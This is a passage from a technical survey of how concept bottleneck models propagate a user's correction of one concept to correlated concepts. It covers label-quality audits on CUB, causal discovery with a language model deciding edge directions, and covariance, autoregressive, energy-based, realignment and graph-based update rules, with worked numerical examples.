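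How often this happens depends on how much the vote changed. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species labels match the original annotations for only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and for only 84% of those where the annotator was certain. In almost two thirds of the mismatches, the annotator had marked a concept as present and the vote had removed it. The original annotations can also be wrong, because a single crowdworker labelled each image and sometimes marked parts that weren't visible.

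Models trained on the species labels reach a concept accuracy of about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model predicting only the features visible in each photograph would match these labels about 82% of the time. To do much better, a model has to recognise the species and predict its typical features even when they aren't visible.

The correlations are still useful. Yellow-bellied species do tend to have yellow crowns, and a model that uses this will handle the yellow warbler correctly. But an improvement on CUB can't show whether a method has learned how the parts of a bird vary together or only a list of 200 species. A developer could find out by going back to the per-image annotations and measuring the correlations within each species.

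### Asking experts and counting co-occurrences

The most direct way to obtain the structure is to ask an expert in the subject. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* lets the designer specify groups of mutually exclusive concepts, one-way arrows, and two-way links for concepts that are merely correlated. In its graph for CUB, for example, the 11 tail colours form one exclusive group. Experts can also define the concepts and explain how the labels were made. An algorithm cannot reliably infer either from a table of labels.

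But experts' time is expensive, and 112 concepts make 6,216 pairs to check. Anyone who draws an arrow by hand also needs to state what it means. The same paper's graph for faces has an arrow from "high cheekbones" to "narrow eyes". The paper makes no causal claim for its arrows, so a user shouldn't conclude that changing someone's cheekbones would narrow their eyes.

Estimating correlations from the labels takes much less work and covers every pair of concepts. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses these correlations to adjust the remaining concepts after a correction, without changing the underlying model, and reports better accuracy for both concepts and classes. The stochastic bottleneck models of Vandenhirtz and colleagues learn a covariance between concepts for the same purpose. Correlations are enough for corrections if new cases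 resemble the training data, but not for hypothetical changes, because they don't show which concept affects the other, or whether either does.

### Why data usually leave arrows without a direction

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a graph by checking which concepts remain correlated when others are held fixed. In the four-concept example, lung cancer and bronchitis are correlated in the whole population but not among only smokers or only non-smokers. An algorithm can therefore conclude that no edge joins them. With enough data, it would find the three real edges, which connect bronchitis to smoking, smoking to cancer, and cancer to cough.

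The probabilities in the example don't determine which way the arrows point. The share of patients who smoke and have cancer is 6%, which we can calculate as $0.3\times 0.2$, starting from smoking, or as $0.074\times 0.81$, starting from cancer. Both calculations fit the data equally well. Four graphs fit all the probabilities, each with a different concept at the top and every arrow leading away from it. A set of graphs that we can't tell apart with any amount of observational data is called a Markov equivalence class.

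The four graphs disagree about what happens if somebody gives a patient lung cancer:

| Concept at the top | Smoking | Cough | Bronchitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (the true graph) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Bronchitis | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Lung cancer | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Cough | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

Conditioning on lung cancer gives 0.81, 0.80 and 0.54 in all four, because conditioning depends only on the joint probabilities, which are the same. A developer who only wants to support corrections, and who computes them by conditioning, can therefore leave the arrows undirected, but supporting hypothetical changes requires their directions.

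Data do reveal which way some arrows point. When two separate causes have the same effect, they become correlated among people who have that effect. In the Asia network, bronchitis is one cause of shortness of breath and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" is another. If a breathless patient doesn't have bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer become more likely. Only arrows that meet at the effect produce this pattern, so an algorithm can tell which way they point, and sometimes it can then work out the directions of neighbouring edges. Experiments, or knowing which event came first, can reveal other directions.

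All this assumes that the table includes every common cause. If we delete the smoking column, cancer and bronchitis stay correlated whatever else we hold fixed, and an algorithm that makes this assumption will draw an edge between them. De Felice and colleagues use such an algorithm and leave hidden common causes to future work. In CUB, the species is a hidden common cause unless the developer includes it in the table.

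### Adding a language model

De Felice and colleagues build a causal graph with a three-step pipeline. It combines causal discovery with a language model, which they use to decide the edges that the data don't determine.

They first needed labelled concepts, which most of their datasets already had. For one set of chest x-rays without concept labels, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list relevant features. They dropped features that were too long, too similar to each other or apparently absent from the images, then labelled the x-rays with a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Such a model may give similar scores to features with similar descriptions, so the labelling could itself add correlations.

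The next step is to run an algorithm called Greedy Equivalence Search. It starts with a graph that has no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that most improves a score for how well the graph fits the data. When no addition helps, it removes edges for as long as that improves the score. The resulting graph has both directed and undirected edges.

The language model then classifies each undirected edge. A search collects web pages and abstracts of scientific papers, and the five most relevant passages go into the prompt. The model picks one of three answers: changing the first concept changes the second, changing the second changes the first, or there is no causal relationship. De Felice and colleagues repeat the question ten times and take the most frequent answer, then either give the edge a direction or remove it.

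They tested the pipeline on 10,000 simulated cases from each of five networks whose true edges are known. Besides Asia, they used Sachs (proteins in human cells), Insurance (car insurance risks), Alarm (patient monitoring) and Hailfinder (hail forecasts).

| Network | True edges | Incorrect after discovery | Incorrect after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 17 | 7 |
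| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 22 | 22 |

On Sachs, the discovery algorithm found all 17 real edges but directed none of them. An edge with no direction counts as incorrect here, so the algorithm appears to fail completely until the language model corrects its output. De Felice and colleagues also report a second score with a different penalty for each type of mistake, and the algorithm could only have got that score by finding every real edge and leaving them all undirected. By the same arithmetic, the language model directed ten edges correctly, reversed one and deleted six real ones.

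For Sachs, the researchers also gave the language model documents that included the original paper on the network. Without any documents, 12 edges were incorrect instead of 7. A developer with a good paper on her own subject can do the same, but the result is weaker evidence about subjects that nobody has written up. A stronger language model also made a large difference. In a separate comparison using the same style of prompt, GPT-4o left an average of 8.5 incorrect edges on Sachs and GPT-5 left 3.

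On Hailfinder, three language models, each tested with four prompts, all got the same score, which suggests that the algorithm had left them little or nothing to decide. The pipeline doesn't query the language model about edges that already have a direction or pairs with no edge, so the model can't correct a wrong direction or add a missing edge. The one remaining error in the Asia network is a missing arrow from "been in Asia" to "tuberculosis", so correcting a patient's travel history would not change the estimate for tuberculosis.

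Skipping discovery works badly. When the researchers asked a language model about all 666 pairs of variables in Alarm, it got 543 wrong, compared with 13 for the discovery algorithm. But discovery needs plenty of data. With 100 cases instead of 10,000, the whole pipeline got 15 edges wrong on Sachs and 56 on Hailfinder.

A more basic limitation is that none of the three permitted answers describes two concepts with a hidden common cause. If smoking isn't in the table, the correct answer for cancer and bronchitis is "no causal relationship", which deletes an edge that corrections could have used. The answers also don't suit concepts related by definition, such as "small" and "medium", where each value excludes the other but neither causes the other. A prompt with separate answers for these cases would keep information that the pipeline now discards.

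### The coloured digits

In the coloured-digit test by De Felice and colleagues, green marked odd digits in training but even digits in the test pictures, so there was good reason for the language model to delete the edge that discovery had found between colour and parity.

All the models, including the paper's own model, still misread the test pictures at first, because the part of the network that processes the image had learned the false pattern. The paper's model did better only when users corrected the number, because it then relied on the number alone, while the others still used colour as well.

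Whether the deleted edge was spurious depends on whether the question is about the training pictures or about colour and parity in general. The experimenters chose the colour of each training picture according to its digit, so the digit determined the colour. Using the same procedure to make a picture of a 4 instead of a 3 would have produced a different colour. The language model drew on the general knowledge that colour and parity are unrelated, which was the right basis here because the test pictures were made by a different procedure. General knowledge is good for predicting which links will hold in a new setting, but less good for finding links peculiar to one dataset, which can still be useful for correcting cases from that dataset.

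### What one wrong edge does to a later edit

Suppose the pipeline reverses the edge between smoking and lung cancer in the four-concept graph. If a user asks what would happen if a patient developed cancer, the estimate for smoking rises from 0.30 to 0.81 and the estimate for bronchitis rises with it. Both are collateral changes. The same reversed edge causes missed propagation when the user asks what would happen if a patient took up smoking. The estimate for cancer stays at 0.07 when it should rise to 0.20, and the estimate for cough does not rise from 0.24 to 0.32 as it should.

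Reversing an edge does not affect corrections made by conditioning, as long as the developer fits the probabilities to the new graph and the graph stays in the same equivalence class. But the models of De Felice and colleagues pass corrections only to descendants, so a reversed edge would misdirect corrections as well.

A missing edge harms both kinds of edit. Without the edge between smoking and cancer, the graph splits into two unconnected parts, so correcting cancer no longer changes smoking or bronchitis, and correcting smoking no longer changes cancer or cough.

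De Felice and colleagues weight these mistakes differently. Their score penalizes an invented edge by 1, a reversed edge by 1/3 and a missing edge by 1/4, because they consider it riskier to introduce spurious correlations than to lose real ones. This weighting is reasonable if the model will face new settings, but for someone who mainly corrects familiar cases by conditioning, a missing edge is worse than a reversed one.

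Measuring ordinary accuracy won't reveal either mistake. When the researchers randomly flipped, added or removed edges, the accuracy of the final prediction on Sachs was 65.1% with 5% of the edges altered and 65.0% with all of them altered. On Hailfinder it fell only from 74.0% to 72.4%. They present this as robustness, which it is for the final prediction, but it also means that a model can predict well with a graph that is almost entirely wrong. They did not report how well corrections worked on the altered graphs.

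### Whether trained models capture the relations

Even if the developer knows the true structure, a trained model may have learned a different one. Heidemann and colleagues edited a CUB photograph to remove the bird's bill, and their model still predicted the bill concepts with high confidence. It still predicted two of the three after they removed the whole head.

One controlled experiment used generated pictures of simple 3D shapes and varied how often two shapes appeared together. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) always appeared together in training, the model recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy in pictures where the shapes appeared independently, but the icosphere with only 43%. It had learned the easier shape and used it as a proxy for the other. At a correlation of 0.89, with half the training data, an ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem because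 it contained the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.94, giving extra weight to training pictures with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 72% to 81%.

Proxies make it risky to extend a correction to correlated concepts. Suppose a picture contains a torus but no icosphere, and the model reports both. The user deletes the icosphere. If the model applies the strong correlation from training, it will also lower its estimate for the torus, which it had correctly reported. A model that relies on a proxy makes its mistakes mainly where the correlation does not hold. Users correct those mistakes, so the correlation may be much weaker among corrected cases than in the training data.

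Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, seem to have found the opposite problem, that related concepts may not have similar vectors inside a model. For each CUB concept, they compared the three concepts with the most similar vectors to the three with the most similar effect on the predicted species. In concept embedding models, the two lists overlapped by 6%, when chance would give about 3%. The overlap was 73% for vectors that only recorded which training photographs had each concept.

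They then used each set of vectors to fill in uncorrected concepts from the most similar corrected ones. The co-occurrence vectors made corrections on CUB more effective when users had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. The models' own vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. A model can predict two concepts from the same part of an image, as Heidemann and colleagues observed, and still represent them with dissimilar vectors. The results from Raman and colleagues are a reason to estimate relations between concepts from labels rather than from the vectors. However, they judged success by co-occurrence, not causation. In one of their tests, each digit always had its own colour, and they counted it as a failure when a model did not place a digit close to its colour. De Felice and colleagues wanted to delete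 this kind of link.

The newest test, by Saralajew and colleagues, connects the proxies to CUB's labels. They trained a network that scores each concept from a single small patch of the photograph, so they could see which patch produced the score. With per-species labels, the patch lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often used the head, which is the best clue to the species, to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%, so the per-species labels caused much of the problem.

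Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, barely more than blurring a random area did, although it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. They didn't test edits, but they explain why these results matter for editing. If a score for "curved beak" tracks the species, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence about the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score then gives the label predictor a value with a different meaning from the one it learned.

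## Updating correlated concepts from learned statistics

Even if a developer has studied her concept labels and expects their correlations to hold for new cases, she still needs a rule for re-estimating the other concepts when she corrects one. Several kinds of model learn such a rule from the labels, without a causal graph. The stochastic concept bottleneck model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues is the easiest to follow because readers can check its updates by hand.

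### Logits that vary together

A standard bottleneck model computes one logit for each concept. The stochastic model computes a probability distribution over whole lists of logits. For an input $x$, the list $\eta$ follows a multivariate normal distribution:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)).$$

The mean $\mu(x)$ gives the central estimate of each logit, and the diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ gives each logit's variance. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two logits, which is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

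To make a prediction, the model draws a list of logits, converts each to a probability, and sets the corresponding concept to 1 with that probability and to 0 otherwise. The label predictor receives only these binary values, which prevents leakage. Vandenhirtz and colleagues draw 100 lists per input and average the resulting label predictions.

The training data contain only yes-or-no labels, so the network has to learn the covariance from which labels occur together. It does this through the first part of the training loss, which multiplies the probabilities that each sampled list of logits gives to the true concept values. The loss is higher when the average of these products is lower. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bird whose body and crown are equally likely to be both yellow or both dark. If the logits are independent, the true pair gets a probability of one quarter at best. If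 they are strongly correlated and vary widely, about half the samples make yellow likely for both parts and the other half make it unlikely for both, so the true pair gets a probability close to one half.

The second part of the loss penalises wrong labels. The third discourages unnecessary links by penalising the off-diagonal entries of the inverse of $\Sigma$. Such an entry is zero if its two logits are independent given all the others.

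A developer can use one global covariance matrix for the whole dataset, which she can print and inspect, or have the network compute a new matrix for each input. Vandenhirtz and colleagues call the second option amortized, and they recommend it unless there is good reason to think that the dependencies between concepts are the same for every input.

The per-input version has an advantage because $\Sigma(x)$ describes what is still uncertain after the network has processed the picture, rather than how often concepts occur together in the dataset. Learning that a bird's body is yellow should change the estimate for its crown a lot if a branch hides the crown, but very little if the crown is in plain view. A per-input covariance can represent this difference, unlike a global one. On CUB, however, the species-level labels provide little training signal for learning it.

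### From one corrected logit to the others

When a user corrects a set $\mathcal{S}$ of concepts, the model gives them new logits $\eta'_{\mathcal{S}}$. Let $R$ be the set of remaining concepts. A matrix $K$, computed from the covariance, determines how far their logits move for a given change in the corrected ones:

$$K = \Sigma_{R\mathcal{S}}\,\Sigma_{\mathcal{S}\mathcal{S}}^{-1}.$$

The standard formulas for a normal distribution then supply the new mean and covariance of the remaining logits:

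$$\bar{\mu}_R = \mu_R + K\,(\eta'_{\mathcal{S}} - \mu_{\mathcal{S}}), \qquad \bar{\Sigma}_R = \Sigma_{RR} - K\,\Sigma_{\mathcal{S}R}.$$

If the user corrects only concept $i$, the formula for the mean of another concept $j$ becomes

$$\bar{\mu}_j = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta'_i - \mu_i).$$

The other logit therefore moves in proportion to how far the corrected logit moved.

The user says only that the concept is true, so the model has to set the new logit. The old rule of thumb sets it to the 95th percentile of the training logits. When the edit also updates correlated concepts, this rule can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose the logit for a yellow body is already 3, the 95th percentile is 2, and the user confirms that the body is yellow. The rule lowers the body's logit by 1. If that logit has variance 1 and its covariance with the crown's logit is 0.8, the crown's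 logit falls by 0.8, although the user's confirmation should have raised it.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the corrected logit to move in the direction of the correction, but not too far. They draw a 99% confidence region around the model's own estimate and choose the point in it that makes the user's value most probable. For a single concept, the region is

$$\frac{(\eta'_i - \mu_i)^2}{\Sigma_{ii}} \le 6.63,$$

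so the logit moves by 2.58 standard deviations.

Let concept 1 be "yellow body" and concept 2 "yellow crown". Their logits have means of $-1$ and $-0.5$, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. At these means, the probability of a yellow body is 0.27 and that of a yellow crown is 0.38. The user sets "yellow body" to true, which moves its logit from $-1$ to 1.58. For the crown,

$$\bar{\mu}_2 = -0.5 + 0.8 \times 2.58 = 1.56,$$

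and the probability at this mean is 0.83. The variance of the crown's logit falls from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If the covariance is 0, the crown's logit keeps its mean of $-0.5$ and its variance of 1, and the probability stays at 0.38, as in a standard bottleneck model.

The confidence region also allows less movement when corrections fit together poorly. Suppose the user corrects both concepts and the two logits move by equal amounts. Each can move by 2.88 if she sets both concepts to true, but by only 0.96 if she sets the body to true and the crown to false, because this combination is unlikely under the model. The label predictor still receives her exact values, so the smaller movement weakens only the effect on the concepts she did not correct.

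### How the update differs from Bayes' rule

The figures 0.38 and 0.83 are calculated at the crown's mean logit. Averaging over the whole distribution, as the model does when it samples, gives 0.40 before the correction and 0.81 after.

Bayes' rule gives a much smaller increase. Before the correction, about 30% of the model's samples have a yellow body and 15% have both a yellow body and a yellow crown, so the crown is yellow in about 49% of samples with a yellow body. The two results differ because the formulas condition on a logit of 1.58, while the user reported only that the body is yellow. The body is often yellow in samples with a much lower logit. In this example, leaving the crown at 0.40 would be more accurate than raising it to 0.81, even if the model's distribution were exactly right.

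The difference is smaller when logits vary widely. If we multiply all the logits by a number so large that each concept depends only on its logit's sign, the crown's probability starts at 0.31. Bayes' rule raises it to 0.85, and the confidence-region rule raises it above 0.99. The confidence-region rule is then much better than leaving the crown unchanged, though still overconfident.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested their rule by the accuracy it produced, and on CUB it made corrections more effective than the percentile rule did. Accuracy does not reveal overconfidence, because an estimate of 0.99 counts the same as one of 0.85 if both are on the right side of 0.5. A developer who plans to show updated probabilities to a doctor should first compare them with how often the concepts are actually present.

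### What the experiments found

Vandenhirtz and colleagues used three datasets. They generated the first, which had 50,000 cases and 100 concepts, using a random covariance matrix to produce the concept logits. The second was CUB, and the third was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Nobody had labelled concepts in CIFAR-10, so they took 143 concepts that earlier researchers had obtained from the language model GPT-3. They then labelled each picture with these concepts using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text.

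They trained each model with ten random seeds. Before any correction, the models predicted the label with these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Synthetic | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, hard values | 58.4 | 67.7 | 69.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 58.0 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Autoregressive | 59.6 | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| Stochastic, global covariance | 58.4 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
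| Stochastic, per-input covariance | 59.0 | 69.9 | 71.7 |

No model was best on all three datasets. The stochastic models were at least as accurate as the standard bottleneck, so learning a covariance did not reduce accuracy.

The models differed more once the researchers began correcting concepts, starting with the most uncertain. On all three datasets, concept accuracy rose fastest in the stochastic models. Their label accuracy also improved more over the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy user is likely to make. The autoregressive model matched or overtook them on label accuracy only when users had corrected nearly every concept. The per-input covariance did better on the photographs, and the global covariance did slightly better on the synthetic data, where the true covariance was the same for every case.

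Choosing concepts at random made corrections less effective for every model, but the stochastic models still outperformed the others. On CIFAR-10, the first random corrections made the concepts more accurate without a matching gain in label accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to noise in the CLIP labels.

The design favours the stochastic models in two ways. The researchers trained the concept embedding model without the random edits that its inventors use to prepare it for corrections. Each test set also had the same correlations as its training set, so the experiments measure the benefit of learned statistics only where those statistics still hold.

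The stochastic model also processed the CUB test set as quickly as a standard bottleneck model, while the autoregressive model took 15 times as long. Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed, because the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. CUB's 112 concepts require 6,328 separate numbers, and the 892 concepts that the researchers used for a larger photograph collection require 398,278.

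### Adding a covariance to an existing model

A hospital with a working bottleneck model may not be able to retrain it. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) keep the trained model frozen, use its logits as the mean of the normal distribution, and train only a small module that supplies the covariance. Training the module on CUB took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for training a stochastic model from scratch. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which matters if a regulator has approved the original model.

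Hoffmann and colleagues measured how well corrections worked by computing the area under the curve of label accuracy against the number of corrections, where 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.955, the same model with the added covariance 0.968, and a stochastic model trained from scratch 0.967. The model trained from scratch was still better for the first few corrections. Including corrections in the module's training raised its score to 0.970, but this took almost four hours, which eliminated the time saving.

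This evidence comes from one dataset, and the competing model may have been weak. Hoffmann and colleagues report a label accuracy of 65.5% for their fully trained stochastic model before any correction, while the same design with a global covariance reached 68.2% in the original experiments. The comparison with the frozen model is more reliable because both versions use the same concept predictor.

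The normal distribution can also include a residual channel, which earlier models left unchanged after a correction. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) give the residual variables their own logits and learn how these vary with the concept logits, so a correction updates them by the same formulas as the concept logits. Their training loss also penalises wrong label predictions made after all the named concepts have been corrected, to keep the label predictor from relying on the residual variables alone.

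Experiments with incomplete concept lists tested the design after reducing CUB's list from 112 concepts to 22. They also used Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with its list reduced from 85 concepts to nine. With 20 residual variables, the model predicted labels more accurately than competing designs, and corrections remained effective. But residual variables have no names, so a user cannot check whether a correction changed them correctly.

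### Predicting concepts one after another

An autoregressive model predicts concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones to predict each later one. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced this design for concept models. The prediction for concept $k$ is

$$p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}).$$

Havasi and colleagues weight samples so that a correction can affect earlier concepts as well as later ones. The model generates many complete lists of concept values, using the user's value for each corrected concept. It then weights each list by the probability that the model would have produced the user's values itself.

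In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 patients smoke, and cancer affects 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Suppose the model predicts smoking first and cancer second, and the user sets cancer to true. Among 1,000 sampled patients, the 300 smokers each get a weight of 0.20 and the 700 non-smokers each get 0.02. The smokers' total weight is 60 and the non-smokers' is 14, so the estimate for smoking becomes $60/74 = 0.81$, which matches the earlier result from Bayes' rule. Unlike the confidence-region rule, this weighting conditions on the fact that the user reported.

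In practice, the order of the concepts affects the estimates, though it would not if the model had learned every probability perfectly and drew unlimited samples. When a user corrects the first concept, the model generates all the others with that value already in place. If she instead corrects the last of 112 concepts, the model generates the other 111 without using the correction, and the lists that fit it better then get more weight. If only a few of the 200 samples fit well, the estimates depend heavily on those few.

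Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model predicted every concept correctly in 81.4% of CUB photographs, compared with 68.0% for a model that predicted the same hard concepts independently. Label accuracy rose less, from 79.5% to 81.7%. Corrections worked better in the autoregressive model than in any other model they tested, both on CUB and on hospital records. They state that the method is for correcting mistakes and not for counterfactuals, because the order in which a model predicts concepts is not a causal order.

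### Scoring whole combinations

A covariance describes concepts only in pairs, so it can miss relationships that involve three or more. Suppose "wings all one colour" is true if the upper and lower wing are both black or both white, and all four colour combinations are equally common. Knowing the colour of one part doesn't change the probability that the concept is true, but knowing both colours determines whether it is. The concept's logit should therefore rise when both parts are black and when both are white. In a multivariate normal distribution, if two black parts raise the logit, two white parts lower it by the same amount, whatever the covariance.

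Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, let neural networks score entire combinations. The score, called energy, is lower when an input $x$, a list of concepts $c$ and a label $y$ fit together better:

$$E(x,c,y) = E_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c) + \lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y).$$

The global term learns which concepts go together and with which labels. A combination with energy $E$ has probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. Suppose a user confirms a yellow body and only two combinations remain, one with a yellow crown and energy 1, the other with a dark crown and energy 3. The first is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the second, so the probability of a yellow crown is 88%.

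Real concept lists have too many combinations to add up. Correcting one of CUB's 112 concepts leaves $2^{111}$ possible settings of the others for each of 200 species. Xu, Qin and colleagues therefore let concept values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, repeatedly adjust them to lower the energy, and round the result. The search can stop at a combination that is good but not the best, and rounding discards information about each concept's uncertainty.

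Before any correction, the energy-based model got every concept right for 71.3% of CUB photographs, compared with 39.6% for concept embeddings. After corrections, its concept accuracy was higher than that of the other models on CUB, CelebA and AwA2, at every number of corrections. But its label accuracy was lower than that of standard bottleneck and concept embedding models. Xu, Qin and colleagues explain that those models have strict bottlenecks, so correcting a few concepts improves their label accuracy a lot. In the energy-based model, the class term takes the image as a direct input, which acts as a residual channel and can still push the prediction towards the old label after the concepts have changed.

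### Training a network to revise the list

Instead of using a probability distribution, a developer can train a second network to revise the concept predictions after each correction. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi and colleagues train a realignment network that takes the original predictions with the user's values inserted and returns new estimates for the other concepts. A final step restores any of the user's values that the network changed.

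During training, a simulated user starts from the model's predictions for a training picture and corrects one concept after another with its true label. The network is penalised for errors in the revised list at every step. It can be added to a finished model or trained together with it. The revised list also determines which concept the user should check next. If correcting the belly also resolves the breast, the user can move on to the beak.

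Some datasets needed far fewer corrections. On CUB, reducing the concept error (measured as prediction loss) to a tenth of its original value took 11 corrections instead of 23, where one correction covers a whole group such as wing colour. On AwA2, the same reduction took about 16 instead of more than 60, and reaching 98% label accuracy took 12 instead of 19.

Concept predictions improved much less on CelebA, which Singhi and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small number of noisy concepts. The labeling method may also matter. In CUB and AwA2, all pictures of a species have the same concept labels, so a few corrections can reveal the species and therefore all the other labels. In CelebA, each face is labeled separately, so a correction reveals less about the other concepts. Gains will probably be closer to those on CelebA when labels describe individual cases.

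The network also adapts to the order of corrections it sees in training. Singhi and colleagues trained one version on corrections that began with the most uncertain concepts and another on corrections in random order. The second did clearly better when the test corrections came in random order. Doctors are likely to correct whatever they happen to notice, so a developer should record real sessions and imitate them in training.

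### Passing scores along a learned graph

Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, connect related concepts in a graph and let each concept's score influence its neighbours' scores. The edges have no causal meaning. The model learns their weights during training and uses the same graph for every picture. In each round of message passing, every concept gets a weighted mixture of its own score and its neighbours' scores:

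$$v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,v^{\text{old}}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the list of scores, $\tilde{A}$ holds the edge weights plus a link from each concept to itself, $\tilde{D}$ rescales these weights so that well-connected concepts do not get inflated scores, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The model usually runs three rounds, each with its own edges.

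In the earlier example, the body has a score of $-1$ and the crown has a score of $-0.5$. If an edge of weight 1 joins them, one round gives both concepts the average, $-0.75$, before the nonlinear function. If a user raises the body's score to 1.58, both get 0.54. The crown's score rises as intended, but the body's score falls well below the user's value. Unlike the normal distribution, the autoregressive weights and the realignment network, this formula does not keep the value that the user set.

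The formula also mixes in a user's corrections the same way as the network's first guesses, so a doubtful guess can influence its neighbours as much as a verified fact. *ReCBM* (2026) addresses this by using each concept's uncertainty to control which concepts pass on evidence and which the model revises.

On CUB, the graph raised label accuracy from 78.5% to 80.0%, but it made the concept predictions slightly worse. Label accuracy after corrections was also higher with the graph. Corrections took only one pass through the network, whereas an energy-based model needs a repeated search.

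The correction results are hard to apply to real users. For datasets without concept labels, Xu, Weng and colleagues looked up the true class of each misclassified picture and shifted all its concept scores by the average difference between correctly and wrongly classified pictures of that class. A user who corrects one visible feature has much less information, because she does not know the class in advance.

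The learned edges do not reliably show which concepts an edit should change. On CUB, Xu, Weng and colleagues deleted edges one by one whenever label accuracy did not fall. This reduced the graph from 679 edges to 239, and accuracy rose slightly, to 80.4%. In another test, a graph made from 50 concept pairs that ChatGPT described as related predicted labels about as well as the learned graph. Very different graphs can therefore give similar accuracy, even though they would pass a correction on to different concepts.

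### When the learned statistics mislead

Conditioning is the right rule for a correction as long as the learned statistics hold for that case. If 85 of 100 birds with yellow bodies also have yellow crowns, and the pictures do not show which ones, the best estimate of the probability that each bird has a yellow crown is 0.85. Leaving that estimate low would be more accurate for the 15 exceptions but less accurate for the other 85.

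The learned correlation may not hold where people use the model. Suppose birds' bodies and crowns vary independently in a new region. In the two-logit example, correcting the body still raises the crown's estimate from 0.40 to 0.81, when it should stay at 0.40. Every such correction makes the crown's estimate less accurate, and nothing in the formulas shows this.

A developer can check whether the update helps in the new setting by collecting corrected cases from it and labelling the other concepts by hand. If the update raises the estimate for a yellow crown from 0.40 to 0.81, it helps when the crown is yellow in more than about 60% of these cases, the midpoint between the two estimates. The sample should contain only cases that users corrected, because a model's reliance on proxies can make the correlation weaker among them.

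Even when a correlation holds in general, using it to update other concepts can make a correct prediction wrong if the example has a rare combination of concepts. Suppose a bird has a yellow body and a dark crown, and the model has misjudged only the body. When the user corrects the body, the estimate for a yellow crown rises from 0.38 to 0.83, so the model now wrongly predicts a yellow crown. The user can correct the crown too, but only if she notices the change. An interface should therefore list the concepts that an edit has changed, with their old and new values.

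Strong evidence in the picture gives a concept some protection against being flipped wrongly. If the crown's logit had started at $-4$ instead of $-0.5$, the same correction would have raised its probability only from 0.02 to 0.13. Borderline concepts are the most likely to flip. Average accuracy curves hide these errors because many improvements on common combinations outweigh a few errors on rare ones, which in medicine may be patients with unusual diseases.

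A covariance also can't distinguish a cause from an effect, because it is the same whichever concept comes first. Suppose concept 1 is smoking and concept 2 is bronchitis, with the same means, variances and covariance as before. If a doctor reports that a patient has bronchitis, the probability that he smokes rises from 0.27 to 0.74. A rise is right for a correction, but the model also gives 0.74 if the doctor asks what would happen if he caught bronchitis. In that case the estimate should stay at 0.27, because bronchitis doesn't cause smoking. Setting the covariance to zero would fix this answer, but the model would no longer predict a higher chance of bronchitis if he took up smoking.

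## Passing an edit along a causal graph

Unlike a covariance, an arrow in a causal graph has a direction. If a model computes its estimate for bronchitis from its estimate for smoking, editing the smoking estimate changes the bronchitis estimate, but not vice versa.

Three recent designs work this way, each treating an edit as a do-intervention. They differ in where the graph's arrows come from and in how much the input image still matters after the edit. Dominici and colleagues let the network learn its own arrows. De Felice and colleagues want arrows that match the real world, so they derive them from data and a language model. Chen and Zhao assume the graph is given.

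### Learning the arrows

A developer who doesn't know which concepts cause which has to let every concept depend on every other until training has determined this. That creates a loop, because the estimate for cancer depends on the estimate for smoking, which depends on the estimate for cancer.

The causal concept graph model of Dominici and colleagues avoids the loop by estimating every variable twice. (The variables include the label, which they treat as one more concept.) An encoder first turns the input into two vectors for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", as in a concept embedding model. From these vectors alone, the network makes a first estimate $\hat v'_j$ of each variable $j$. It then makes a second estimate of each variable $i$ from the first estimates of all the others:

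$$\hat v_i = f_i\big(\{a_{ji}\,\hat{\mathbf v}'_j\}_{j \neq i}\big).$$

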